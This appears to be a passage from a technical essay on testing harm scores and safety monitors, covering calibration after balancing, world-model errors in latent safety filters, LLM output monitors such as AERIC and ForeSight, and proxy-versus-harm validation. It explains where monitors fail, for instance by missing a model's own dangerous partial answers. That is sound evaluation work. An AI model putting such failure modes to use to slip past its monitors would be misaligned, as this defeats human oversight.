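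The damage to the scores' size follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of harm for a given input are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how typical the input is of harmful cases relative to safe ones. Balancing changes the base-rate odds to 1 and leaves the likelihood ratio alone. If $\pi$ is the true share of harmful cases and $s$ is the score after training at 50% positives, the corrected score $p$ satisfies

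$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

This is the same adjustment as for the guard scores on a balanced benchmark. If the true rate is 2%, the adjustment divides the odds by 49, so a score of 0.9 (odds of 9) becomes a corrected score of about 0.16 (odds of 9/49).

| Score after balanced training | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected for a true rate of 2% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

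A monitor that stops the agent when the uncorrected score exceeds 0.5 would stop it at a real risk of just over 2%.

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, give the same formula in terms of the share of safe cases kept. They note that the formula assumes the model is calibrated on the balanced data and corrects only the error introduced by balancing. They also prove that Platt scaling applied to the probabilities cannot correct a model that is perfectly calibrated on the balanced data, because the required correction is a constant shift in the log-odds (here −3.89). Platt scaling can make this shift if it is applied to the log-odds instead.

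Andersen and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the formula. In their data on undiagnosed diabetes, 4% of people have the condition, so balancing should shift the calibration intercept by about −3.18. With undersampling, one model's intercept moved from −0.20 to −3.42, a shift of −3.22. With SMOTE it moved only to −1.81, so the formula would have overcorrected. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, also found that the formula doesn't work after SMOTE, and attributes this to the artificial cases, which change what positive cases look like as well as how common they are. In a harm data set, SMOTE may create an artificial hazardous case halfway between two real ones, at a position that is safe.

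The evidence is mixed on whether recalibration can undo the harm from balancing. On five data sets, Liu used Platt scaling to reduce the average calibration error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. But the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes simulations in which recalibration could not always undo it. The review also notes that none of the 71 empirical studies in its collection reports a calibration measure, so the problem has been easy to overlook.

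Undersampling has a further drawback when hazards are very rare. In one of Liu's data sets, with 34 positives among 2,417 cases, it left about 50 training cases and raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small training set, because a random sample of the same size with 50% positives did equally badly. But both samples were balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of balance. That would require a sample of 50 cases with the original share of positives, which would contain less than one positive on average.

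### Reweighting and two-part models

Reweighting keeps all the data and multiplies the loss on each hazardous case by a weight $w$. For a network that minimises the weighted loss, this has the same effect on the scores as including $w$ copies of each hazardous case. It multiplies the predicted odds of a hazard by $w$, so dividing those odds by $w$ corrects the scores. In Liu's tests, class weights barely changed the average calibration error (0.058, against 0.052 without them). That may not carry over to neural networks, because half of the models tested were forests of fully grown trees. Most branches of such a tree end in a single class, where weights have no effect. A large weight also makes training less stable. With $w = 49$, one case mislabelled as hazardous counts as much in the loss as 49 safe cases.

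Graded labels cause a problem that neither base-rate correction can solve, because two states can have the same score but need different corrections. Suppose 2% of cases have a label above zero, and the developer discards enough zeros to raise that share to 50%. The model then gives two states a score of 0.2. In the first, the label is always 0.2. Balancing removed none of its cases, so 0.2 is correct. In the second, a quarter of the remaining cases have the label 0.8 and the rest have 0. Before balancing, the chance of a non-zero label there was 1 in 148, so the correct score is about 0.005.

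A two-part model avoids this by learning the two quantities separately:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = P(y > 0 \mid x)\;\mathbb{E}[y \mid x,\, y > 0]$$

The model has two parts, and the final score is the product of their outputs. The first part estimates whether there is any hazard. The developer can train it on balanced data and then apply the base-rate correction. The second part estimates how large the label is. The developer trains it only on hazardous cases, which don't have the excess of zeros.

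The drawback is that the part that estimates size has little data, and its collapse is easy to miss. Suppose that, on the ten states, the hazard detector is perfect but the size part always outputs 0.5, the mean label of the hazardous states. The product is then 0 for the four safe states and 0.5 for the other six. Its correlation with the labels and its spread ratio are both 0.78, and its slope is 1. These values look healthy even though one of the two parts has collapsed. The first check should therefore cover each part separately, using only hazardous cases for the size part.

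### Supplying or keeping the missing information

Changing the training sample doesn't help if the input lacks the necessary information. Adding a sensor is the direct solution, but Kim and colleagues found that a sensor can help even if it is present only during training. They gave a world model camera images as input and trained it to reconstruct both the camera and infrared images. The resulting safety filter needed only the camera in use. With this filter, the robot lifted the wax pan in every trial, compared with 15% of trials with the ordinary camera model.

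The mutual information between a single encoded image and the label stayed low, at 0.15. The improvement seems to come from the model more accurately predicting how temperature changes over time and with the robot's movements. The filter still could not estimate the wax's temperature precisely and often lifted the pan earlier than necessary.

If the encoder discards the information, one option is to add the harm labels to its training. In the maze experiment this did little, and the resulting filter separated only 10% of the scene pairs. A separate encoder that Mootz and colleagues trained on the safety labels alone separated 86%. With all the thresholds set to accept about 2% of hazards, it also refused about half as many safe actions:

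| Filter reads | Scene pairs separated | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Runs ending at a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's latent | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 1% |
| Latent trained jointly with labels | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 0% |
| Separate safety latent | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 6% |

Wall contacts may have increased partly because the ball kept moving instead of stopping. Without any filter, 37% of runs ended at a wall. The separate encoder was a convolutional network, while the other two used a transformer, so the training target may not explain the whole difference. The comparison covers one maze and one world model, with a single training run for each of the two weaker designs, so it cannot show how often joint training would fail with other seeds.

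## Testing the score on input the system itself produced

Test sets usually contain recorded sensor data or text from existing data sets. In use, a harm score often receives input that the system has changed or produced. A robot's own steps change what its camera records. A planner uses scores for states it has only predicted. A text monitor reads a language model's output as the model writes it. An agent acts on whichever option got the lowest score. A score can pass every check on recorded data and still fail in any of these situations, so each needs its own test.

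### The agent's own movement

When a robot turns its head, the whole camera image shifts, even if nothing else in the room moves. This kind of change, caused by the agent's own movement, is called reafference. Sensory change from any other source, such as a ball rolling into view, is called exafference. If a harm score responds to sudden changes in the image, it will rise every time the robot turns its head.

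The usual correction needs a forward model, a network that predicts the next signal from the last one and the action. If $x_t$ is the signal, $a_t$ the action and $f$ the forward model, the corrected signal is the residual

$$e_{t+1} = x_{t+1} - f(x_t, a_t)$$

An accurate forward model cancels the reafference, which leaves only noise and whatever happened for other reasons.

smn-lab's *P0 — reafference (self vs world) in a single CAZ* documents a small simulation of this. A head turns inside a walled arena and measures distances with a single rangefinder. Its forward model just stores the average reading for each heading. While only the head moved, the readings differed from the predictions by about 9.6 mm on average. When an object slid into the arena, the average difference rose to about 90 mm. So the correction can separate the two causes. But the head only rotates, so its movement never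 brings it closer to anything, and a harm score has to work when it does.

A test for harm scores should therefore vary two things independently: whether the agent moves and whether the hazard gets nearer.

| | Hazard gets nearer | Hazard gets no nearer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moves | The robot drives towards a parked cart | The robot turns on the spot |
| Agent stays still | The cart rolls towards the robot | Nothing happens |

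The two approaches should start and end at the same distances, so that the label rises from, say, 0.2 to 0.6 in both. The turn should change the camera image at least as much as the drive does, or the test will be too easy. The table below shows made-up results for two faulty scores:

| Change in | Robot drives to cart | Robot turns | Cart rolls to robot | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
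| Uncorrected score | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Over-corrected score | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |

The uncorrected score rises when the robot turns, as if turning were dangerous. The over-corrected score does not rise when the robot itself drives towards the cart. Averaged over both kinds of approach, the over-corrected score rises by 0.2 instead of 0.4, which could be mistaken for mild compression, so the four results should be reported separately.

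### Subtracting the danger along with the movement

Over-correction happens when a system applies the correction to the harm score instead of the sensor signal. Suppose the robot drives towards the cart and the label rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The robot's own action caused the rise, so a good forward model predicts all of it. If the system subtracts the predicted rise of 0.4, the score stays at 0.2 as the danger grows. If the robot instead starts beside the cart and drives away, the label falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but the system adds the predicted fall back, so the score is still 0.6 when the robot is far away.

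A better forward model makes this worse. If the hazards never move, all changes in proximity come from the agent's own movement, and a perfect correction gives every step of a run the same score. The check for collapse could miss this, because the scores would still differ between runs that start at different distances.

The label records how near the hazard is, whatever the cause, so the harm score should depend on the full current state and be trained on uncorrected labels. The residual shows what caused a change and can still be useful as an extra input, since a cart that moves by itself may keep coming after the robot stops.

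### Latent safety filters and predicted states

A latent safety filter scores the predicted result of an action before the robot carries it out. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), a world model predicts the latent that the proposed action would lead to, and a second network gives that latent a safety value. If the value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise a backup policy takes over. High values are safe, the opposite of a harm score, and a negative value means that the robot will fail whatever it does.

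The value network also learns from predicted states. In simplified form, it learns to satisfy

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(\hat{z}')\right]\right\}$$

where $\ell(z)$ is negative if latent $z$ shows a failure and $\hat{z}'$ is the latent that the world model predicts after action $a$. A state is therefore only as safe as the best future that the world model can find for it. In one experiment, Nakamura and colleagues limited these imagined runs to 25 steps, because longer ones drift away from the training data. Kim and colleagues stopped at 16.

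An error in the world model can affect the score twice, once in training and again in use. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model for a simulated car only on data with straight driving and left turns, the filter marked states as unsafe if the car had to turn right to escape. With complete data, the filter's F1 score for safe states was 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a version given the car's true position. The same figures give the filter an F1 score of 0.948 for unsafe states. But this test used latents encoded from actual images, so it doesn't show how well the filter scores latents that the world model predicts.

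The robot tests involve predictions. A robot arm with a poor policy spilled sweets from an open bag in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. This is good evidence that the whole system helps, but we can't tell from it whether the remaining spills came from the world model, the score or the backup policy.

World-model errors are hard to notice from the inside. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. They tested two existing warning signals. One is disagreement within an ensemble of predictors, and it stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. The other compares two value estimates that both depend on the same world model, and it stayed at zero for several steps after the car had entered the zone. The signal that did rise sharply was the distance between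 the predicted latent and the one inferred from the next image:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert$$

Cao and Bansal's filter searches around the predicted latent for the lowest safety value, and it searches farther when recent errors are larger. They tested it on replays of failed runs in which a real robot arm had to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter rescued twice as many runs as the best earlier filter.

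The prediction error $e_t$ is a useful alarm during operation, but it doesn't measure the error in the score. A detail unrelated to harm can make $e_t$ large, and $e_t$ can be small even when the prediction confuses a tilted vase with a falling one. It can also be small when the encoder has discarded the hazard. In the maze with the movable block, for example, the predicted and observed latents could agree closely because neither includes the block's position.

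### Testing the score at several horizons

A proper test of predicted states needs labels from the states that the agent actually reached:

1. Choose a set of target steps from held-out runs, each with its proximity label.
2. For a horizon of $h$ steps, encode the observation from $h$ steps before the target. Let the world model predict forward from there, using the actions that the agent really took.
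3. Score the predicted state and compare the score with the label of the target step.
4. Repeat this for horizons of 0, 1, 5 and 10 steps, and compute the rank correlation, calibration error and spread ratio for each.

Every horizon should use the same target steps, and therefore the same labels, so that any change in the results comes from the predictions. A horizon of 0 involves no prediction, so its results show how good the score is on real observations.

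The results might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Horizon | Somers' D | Pearson correlation | Spread ratio | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some loss of ranking accuracy is unavoidable because the future is uncertain. But the spread of a calibrated score should shrink along with its correlation, to 0.40 at ten steps. Here the spread stays at 0.80, so the scores at ten steps are twice as extreme as they should be. A separate linear recalibration for each horizon would correct the slope but not improve the ranking.

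If the score ranks cases much less accurately on this input, it is worth training a second network to predict the label directly from the earlier observation, without the world model. If this network ranks the cases better, the earlier observation contained information that the world model lost.

Scores can also go wrong when a world model predicts the average of several possible futures. Suppose a cart ahead of the robot is equally likely to turn left or right, and the robot plans to go left. The chance of a collision is 50%. The average of the two futures has the cart in the middle and the left side free, so a score computed from it could be close to zero. A world model that can sample separate futures avoids this if the system scores each future and then averages the scores.

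Recorded runs are also limited because they contain outcomes only for the actions the agent took. If a filter blocks an action, nobody finds out what it would have led to. A simulator can carry out the blocked action anyway. Mootz and colleagues labelled proposed actions this way, by checking whether the backup policy could still keep the system safe after each one.

### The persistence baseline

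Neighbouring steps are usually similar, so a forecast can look accurate even if it predicts nothing. The persistence baseline simply copies the last value. If a quantity $y$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and its values at neighbouring steps have a correlation of $\rho$, the mean squared error of copying is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y_{t+1} - y_t)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

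The usual measure of a forecast, $R^2$, is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance. For copying it is therefore

$$R^2 = 1 - 2(1-\rho) = 2\rho - 1$$

With a correlation of 0.9, copying already gives an $R^2$ of 0.80. A forward model with an $R^2$ of 0.85 removes only a quarter of the error that copying leaves (0.15 instead of 0.20).

A slightly better baseline pulls the last value towards the mean, by multiplying its distance from the mean by the correlation. This gives an $R^2$ of $\rho^2$. The difference is small at one step and large further ahead. If the correlation falls by the same factor with every step, the results are:

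| Horizon | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the last known value | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| $R^2$ of copying | 0.80 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| $R^2$ of copying, pulled towards the mean | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

At ten steps, copying is worse than always predicting the mean. A model that beats copying may still be useless, so it needs to beat the mean prediction.

In the horizon test, the equivalent baseline is the score of the last real observation, which needs no world model. If this score ranks the later labels as well as the score of the predicted state does, the prediction doesn't improve the ranking. It also helps to test how well the system predicts changes in the label. Copying the last score always predicts no change, so on this test it gets no credit for neighbouring steps being similar.

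### Safety predictions from forecast images

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, tested what happens when a safety evaluator receives forecast images instead of real ones. They used a simulated racing car that had to stay on its track, a simulated cart that had to balance a pole, and a small real car that had to stay in its lane. In each case, they trained the evaluator on real images and tested it on 500 hand-labelled forecast images that differed strongly from the training data.

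| | F1, real images | F1, forecast images | Unsafe called safe, real images | Unsafe called safe, forecast images | The same after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 99.6 | 63.9 | 0.4% | 53% | 7% |
| Cart and pole | 99.7 | 67.2 | 0.5% | 22% | 17% |
| Small real car | 96.2 | 93.0 | 2.7% | 18% | 9% |

The racing-car evaluator was almost perfect on real images, but on a selection of difficult forecast images, it classified more than half of the unsafe ones as safe. On a random mixture of forecasts, it classified 24% of the unsafe images as safe, still about 56 times the rate on real images.

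The last column shows a remedy that needs no new labels. Mao and colleagues made several altered copies of each forecast image, for example by rotating it. They then adjusted the evaluator slightly so that its average output over the copies became more confident. This worked very well for the racing car. But the adjustment pushes scores towards 0 or 1 whether or not the evaluator is right, so the adapted scores need a new calibration check.

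The hand-made labels presumably describe what each forecast image shows, so this test measures only the evaluator's accuracy, not the forecaster's. A second test measures the two together, using labels from the states that the car later reached. For the racing car, the best system with a forecaster had an F1 of 94.6 at 60 frames ahead and 79.0 at 180, while the share of unsafe cases that it called safe rose from 18% to 36%. A simpler network that predicted safety directly from past images did worse. Its F1 fell from 88.0 to 73.8, and the share of unsafe cases that it called safe rose from 27% to 54%. Forecasting images can therefore be worthwhile even if the evaluator is less reliable on some of them. On the small real car, the two systems performed about equally well.

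Mao and colleagues also measured calibration at each horizon. At 180 frames, recalibration lowered the forecasting system's calibration error from 0.052 to 0.0002 and its Brier score from 0.259 to 0.052. At 120 frames, the Brier score fell from 0.238 to 0.056, even though the calibration error was only 0.0026 before recalibration, which should have left almost nothing to correct. This may be because the scores were concentrated in a few bins where their errors cancelled, as happened with COMPRESSED. A reliability diagram for each horizon would show whether they were.

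### The monitored model's own text

Developers often test text monitors on answers from a data set, many of them written by other models. In use, the monitor scores partial answers from one model, which may have its own style and ways of becoming harmful.

Given the same prompt, an ordinary language model computes the same hidden states (its internal activity) for a text whether it reads the text or writes it, apart from rounding. So for a monitor that reads hidden states, the data set differs from the model's own output only in which texts occur.

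This test compares the monitor's scores on the model's own partial answers with its scores on dataset text that has the same label. Both sets need labels from the same procedure, such as sampling continuations from the monitored model. Suppose text labeled near 0.5 gets an average score of 0.52 when it comes from the dataset but 0.31 when the model wrote it. A threshold of 0.4 chosen on the dataset would then miss many of the model's dangerous partial answers. The monitor should not interrupt answers during the test, because that would remove the cases it detects.

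Noisy labels can distort a comparison of scores between the model's own prefixes and dataset prefixes with the same label. If the model's own text is mostly harmless, a label of 0.25 is more likely to overstate the risk by chance for one of its prefixes than for a dataset prefix. The model's prefixes would then have a lower true risk on average, so lower scores for them would be correct. One can check for this by matching prefixes on their labels from one set of continuations, then comparing their average labels from a second, independent set.

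Two monitors from 2026 that forecast harm from hidden states show how much the evidence depends on the labels. *AERIC* (2026) uses a data set in which annotators marked where harmful text begins, and it labels a prefix positive if that point is at most a fixed number of tokens ahead. The monitor adds its harm forecast to a measure of how far the answer has drifted from safe answers to the same prompt, then subtracts evidence that the answer is supportive or cautious. It has 387 trained parameters and slows generation by about 2%.

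*AERIC* used the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to score answers that Qwen3-8B had not written. It reached an AUROC of 0.714 on DiaSafety, a benchmark of conversations, and 0.858 on Harmful Advice. Qwen3Guard's streaming version reached 0.683 and 0.822, but the 95% intervals overlap on both benchmarks, so *AERIC*'s advantage is uncertain.

*AERIC* reports only trigger rates for Qwen3-8B's own answers. Its monitor triggered within the first 64 tokens on 64% of the answers to 320 harmful requests, compared with 11% for Qwen3Guard. But the answers have no labels, so a trigger on a polite refusal counts as much as one on harmful instructions. The monitor had already triggered within eight tokens on 57.5% of the answers, which suggests that it mostly responds to the request. The comparison with Qwen3Guard is also uneven, because *AERIC*'s threshold allows false alarms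 on up to 10% of safe dataset text, while Qwen3Guard used its default decision rule.

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) labeled the monitored model's own answers. Three other language models judged each finished answer, and the paper kept only the answers on which all three agreed. The monitor had to predict this verdict from the hidden states after the first generated token. Leaving out the disputed answers probably made the task easier.

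On the benchmark HarmEval, the monitor reached an F1 of 78.5 for answers by Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 70.0 for the best alternative. Judging by the published accuracies, about 34 of the 86 test answers were harmful. For Qwen3-8B, the monitor's F1 was 83.1, compared with 56.6, but these figures fit only a test set of 94 answers with one harmful answer. The monitor caught that answer and raised one false alarm. Because F1 is averaged over the harmful and harmless classes here, catching that one answer added about 33 points.

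The monitor also scored lower on benchmarks it wasn't trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 for Llama-3.1-8B was between 42 and 59, depending on the training benchmark. For comparison, always answering "harmless" gives 38 on HarmEval. After a single token, the hidden states mainly contain information about the prompt, so the monitor may have learned which prompts in its training benchmark lead to harmful answers.

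The monitor by Kavumba and colleagues reads only text, which makes it easier to use with a different language model. But its streaming test also feeds in finished benchmark answers one token at a time, so the test doesn't show how the monitor scores text that a newly deployed model writes.

### Choosing the lowest score

An agent that picks the option with the lowest harm score tends to pick one whose score is too low. Suppose 16 options all have a true harm of 0.3, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of 16 such errors averages −1.77 standard deviations, so the chosen option's score averages 0.3 − 0.177, or about 0.12, even though its true harm is 0.3.

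| Number of options | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lowest score | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| True harm of the chosen option | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Choosing the option with the lowest score is still worthwhile if the options differ in true harm. Suppose their true harms also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of 16 scores then averages 0.05, and the true harm of the chosen option averages 0.175. That is much better than picking at random, but 3.5 times the harm the score indicates. Selecting the lowest score causes less underestimation when the options share part of their error, because a shared error moves all the scores together and doesn't affect the choice.

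Good calibration on the whole test set doesn't prevent this problem. Suppose true harm varies between situations with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, but all the options within a situation are equally harmful. Recalibrating on the pooled data would move the scores only a fifth of the way toward the mean, because most of their variation reflects differences in true harm. In a situation with a true harm of 0.3, the lowest of 16 recalibrated scores would still average 0.16.

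Latent safety filters also choose actions by their own safety estimates during training. The formula for the safety value takes the maximum over all actions, so it favours actions whose safety the network overestimates. That maximum then becomes part of the training target for earlier states, so the error can spread to their values too.

Selected cases therefore need labels from data that played no part in the selection. A robot can carry out the chosen action in a simulator, and a judge can assess new continuations of the chosen text. Scoring the chosen option again with the same network doesn't help, because the same input gives the same error. Labeling a randomly chosen option from each situation is also useful for comparison. If the labels exceed the scores by 0.18 on average for the selected options, but there is no average gap for the random ones, the selection is causing the gap.

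The same applies when setting a threshold. Mootz and colleagues use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the scores of known hazards. With 199 hazards and a tolerated miss rate of 2%, the filter refuses every action that scores at least as high as the fourth-lowest-scoring hazard. A new hazard is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 places in the ranking, and four of those are below the threshold, so the chance of missing it is 4/200, or 2%.

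This reasoning holds only if the new hazard comes from the same process as the 199 calibration hazards. Suppose those came from single proposals, but in use the planner picks the lowest-scoring of 16 options. If all 16 are hazards with independent errors, the chance that the lowest score is below the threshold is about $1 - 0.98^{16}$, or 28%. To keep the miss rate at 2%, the calibration hazards have to go through the same selection as the actions the filter will check.

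## Checking the proxy against actual harm and new conditions

A harm score that has passed the earlier tests agrees with its proximity labels. Whether it also predicts harm depends on how well those labels track harm, and checking this requires a second set of labels that record the target harm itself. The tests also need repeating when the system moves to a new setting, because the relation between score, proximity and harm can change.

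### When proximity and harm come apart

If a car drifts off an empty road and hits a barrier, the time-to-collision between vehicles never falls because no other vehicle is near. A model that had learned this label perfectly would score the whole drive as safe. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, criticise existing near-miss models for oversimplifying collision geometry. Their own model also counts near misses between vehicles and infrastructure, according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*.

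In a slow queue of traffic, the proximity label overstates harm. A driver closes to within a second of the car ahead every few metres, so the label stays high. Hardly any of these encounters end in a collision, and one that did would probably only dent a bumper.

If a score matches its labels exactly, its correlation with target harm is the same as the labels' correlation with target harm. If the match is imperfect, the two known correlations only set limits on the third. Let $r_1$ be the Pearson correlation between scores and labels, and $r_2$ the one between labels and target harm. The correlation between scores and target harm then lies in the range

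$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

With $r_1 = 0.8$ and $r_2 = 0.6$, the correlation between the score and harm is 0.48 ± 0.48, or anywhere from 0 to 0.96, because the model may have learned either the part of the label that is related to harm or the part that isn't. Checking the score against the proxy and the proxy against harm therefore can't replace comparing the score directly with harm, even when both checks give good results.

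### Labelling a sample for target harm

A target label might come from a crash report, a simulation run to the end, or an expert who checks whether the instructions in an answer would work. Such labels are expensive, so the sample will be small. If 1% of cases are harmful, a random sample of 200 will contain about two harmful ones. Labelling only high-scoring cases finds more, but it leaves out the harmful cases that the score missed. Sampling high-scoring and low-scoring cases separately, then weighting the results by each group's share of all cases, is better.

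Suppose a monitor has scored 10,000 answers, 500 of them above its threshold. Experts examine 100 answers from above the threshold and find 40 harmful ones, then examine 100 from below and find 2. Each examined answer from above represents 5 answers, and each one from below represents 95, so the estimated totals are 200 harmful answers above the threshold and 190 below. The monitor therefore catches only about half of the harmful answers, even though 95% of those found in the sample (40 of 42) were above the threshold. The estimate of 190 is very uncertain, because 2 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of 0.2% to 7%, or about 20 to 670 missed answers. Most of the remaining labelling budget should therefore go to answers below the threshold.

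The analyst then repeats the earlier tests on this sample, using the same weights. For the ranking test, 50 harmful and 50 harmless cases are enough to estimate an AUROC of 0.8 to within about 0.09 either way, if the cases are independent. The score will usually fail the calibration test at first, because a proximity score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm. A recalibration map fitted to the target labels can convert the score into a probability of harm, provided the same map holds for everyone and everything the system deals with.

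That condition needs its own test. Let $H$ be 1 if a case is harmful and 0 if not, and let $G$ be the group it belongs to, such as a building, a road type or a language. At every score $s$ and for every group $g$, we want

$$P(H = 1 \mid S = s,\, G = g) = P(H = 1 \mid S = s)$$

A simple version is a logistic regression of target harm on the score and a marker for the group. The marker's coefficient should be near 0. If it is 0.7, the odds of harm in the marked group are about twice those in the other group at the same score.

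### A health score that predicted cost

The best-known failure of this kind comes from medicine. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial score that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for a care programme, and those from the 55th to the 96th could join depending on what their doctor said.

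The score was meant to predict need, but its developer trained it to predict cost. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found 48,772 excess chronic conditions among Black patients.

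Checking the score against cost, even separately by race, would have missed this because Black patients had similar recorded costs to healthier white patients with the same scores. An overall correlation with illness might have missed it too, since sicker people generally cost more to treat. Finding the problem required comparing how sick Black and white patients with the same scores were. A more accurate model of cost would not have fixed it. In testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) blamed the gap between what such systems should predict and what they do predict.

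Proximity labels can have the same fault if they depend on how thoroughly someone recorded the danger. Suppose a robot's labels come from logged contacts, and the sensors in one warehouse detect only half of the contacts. A score calibrated on the logs then corresponds to twice as many real contacts there as in a warehouse whose sensors detect all of them.

### Hard braking and near-crashes as stand-ins for crashes

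Traffic researchers have tested their proxies against actual harm for decades. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) cite two conditions that an earlier study set for using near-crashes in place of crashes: the two must have similar causes, and their frequencies must be strongly correlated. They test the second condition for hard braking, which they treat as a sign that a driver had to avoid something. Their data cover about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia, and include braking events from cars connected to Google's Android Auto and ten years of police-reported crashes.

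Hard braking is an attractive proxy because it provides more data, with 18 times as many road segments having braking events as reported crashes. The study relates the crash rate to the logarithm of the braking rate, holding road type, lanes, ramps and curves constant. The coefficient is 0.23 in Virginia (standard error 0.02) and 0.02 in California (standard error 0.007). If the logarithm is natural, a road with twice the braking rate has a crash rate about 17% higher in Virginia and 1.4% higher in California.

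Li, Shahane and colleagues conclude that hard braking is a reliable proxy for crash risk on a road segment. The relation is statistically significant in both states, but with this many segments even a tiny effect would be significant, and the effect in California is tiny. Their example is a stretch of Californian freeway between two ramps, with more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average braking rate for the state's freeways. In their model, 70 times as much braking is associated with only about 9% more crashes, while a ramp multiplies the crash rate by about 3.5. Ramps cause hard braking, so the ramp coefficient may include part of the braking effect. Still, someone who knows the road layout would learn little more about crash risk from the braking data in California.

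Because the states differ, a model that predicts crashes from braking and was fitted in Virginia would also be wrong in California. The braking data come from a single month, September 2025, so the study can only capture risks that stay the same for years. It also doesn't report how much the braking data improve crash predictions for new segments, which would be the more useful test.

For single events, the evidence that near-crashes can stand in for crashes depends on severity. In *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), raters graded 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP2 by severity, and analysts compared them with crashes and ordinary driving. The paper finds near-crashes useful for modelling moderate- and high-severity events, but leaves it to future research to find better surrogates for extreme crashes, which a harm score most needs to predict.

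Extreme value theory tries to get from near misses to a crash probability without waiting for crashes. *The effect of data transformation on the severe event prediction* calls it the state-of-the-art method for predicting accident frequency from traffic interactions. One version takes the shortest time-to-collision at a junction on each day and reverses its sign, so that larger values are more dangerous and 0 is a collision. The analyst fits a distribution with centre $\mu$, scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$ to these daily extremes and reads off the probability of reaching 0:

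$$P(\text{crash on a given day}) = 1 - \exp\left\{-\left(1 - \frac{\xi\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

Suppose the fit gives $\mu = -2$ seconds and $\sigma = 0.4$ seconds. The result then depends almost entirely on the shape:

| Shape $\xi$ | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 (as a limit) | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily crash probability | 0 | 0.10% | 0.67% | 1.7% |
| Average days between crashes | never | 1,024 | 149 | 58 |

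A few weeks of observation may not be enough to tell these shapes apart, which is why Li, Cao and colleagues object that the method relies on strong assumptions about the tail that are hard to verify. The extrapolated probability is still useful, but like any prediction, it has to be tested against recorded crashes.

### When people disagree about harm

A crash either happened or it didn't, but for text the target label is often a person's judgement, and people disagree. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm), giving 15,000 ratings. A language model had written the prompts to match set levels of harm between 0 and 1.

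The designed levels and the human ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.59. The researchers call this strong, but it also means that people can rate a language model's 0.6 very differently. The choice of prompts probably lowered the correlation, because 64% of them had designed levels between 0.4 and 0.6, where small differences are hard to rank. People disagreed most about prompts with levels from 0.4 to 0.8. One such prompt asks which tools or objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

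Some of the disagreement is systematic. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings on average, while men and people who were more educated or more liberal gave lower ones. Such traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, compared with 27.3% for features of the prompts. Li, Mire and colleagues argue that disagreement is a signal and should not be averaged away as noise. Their data only partly support this, because each person rated each prompt once. The study therefore can't separate lasting differences between people from ratings that the same person would change a week later. Asking some raters twice would show how much of the disagreement is label noise.

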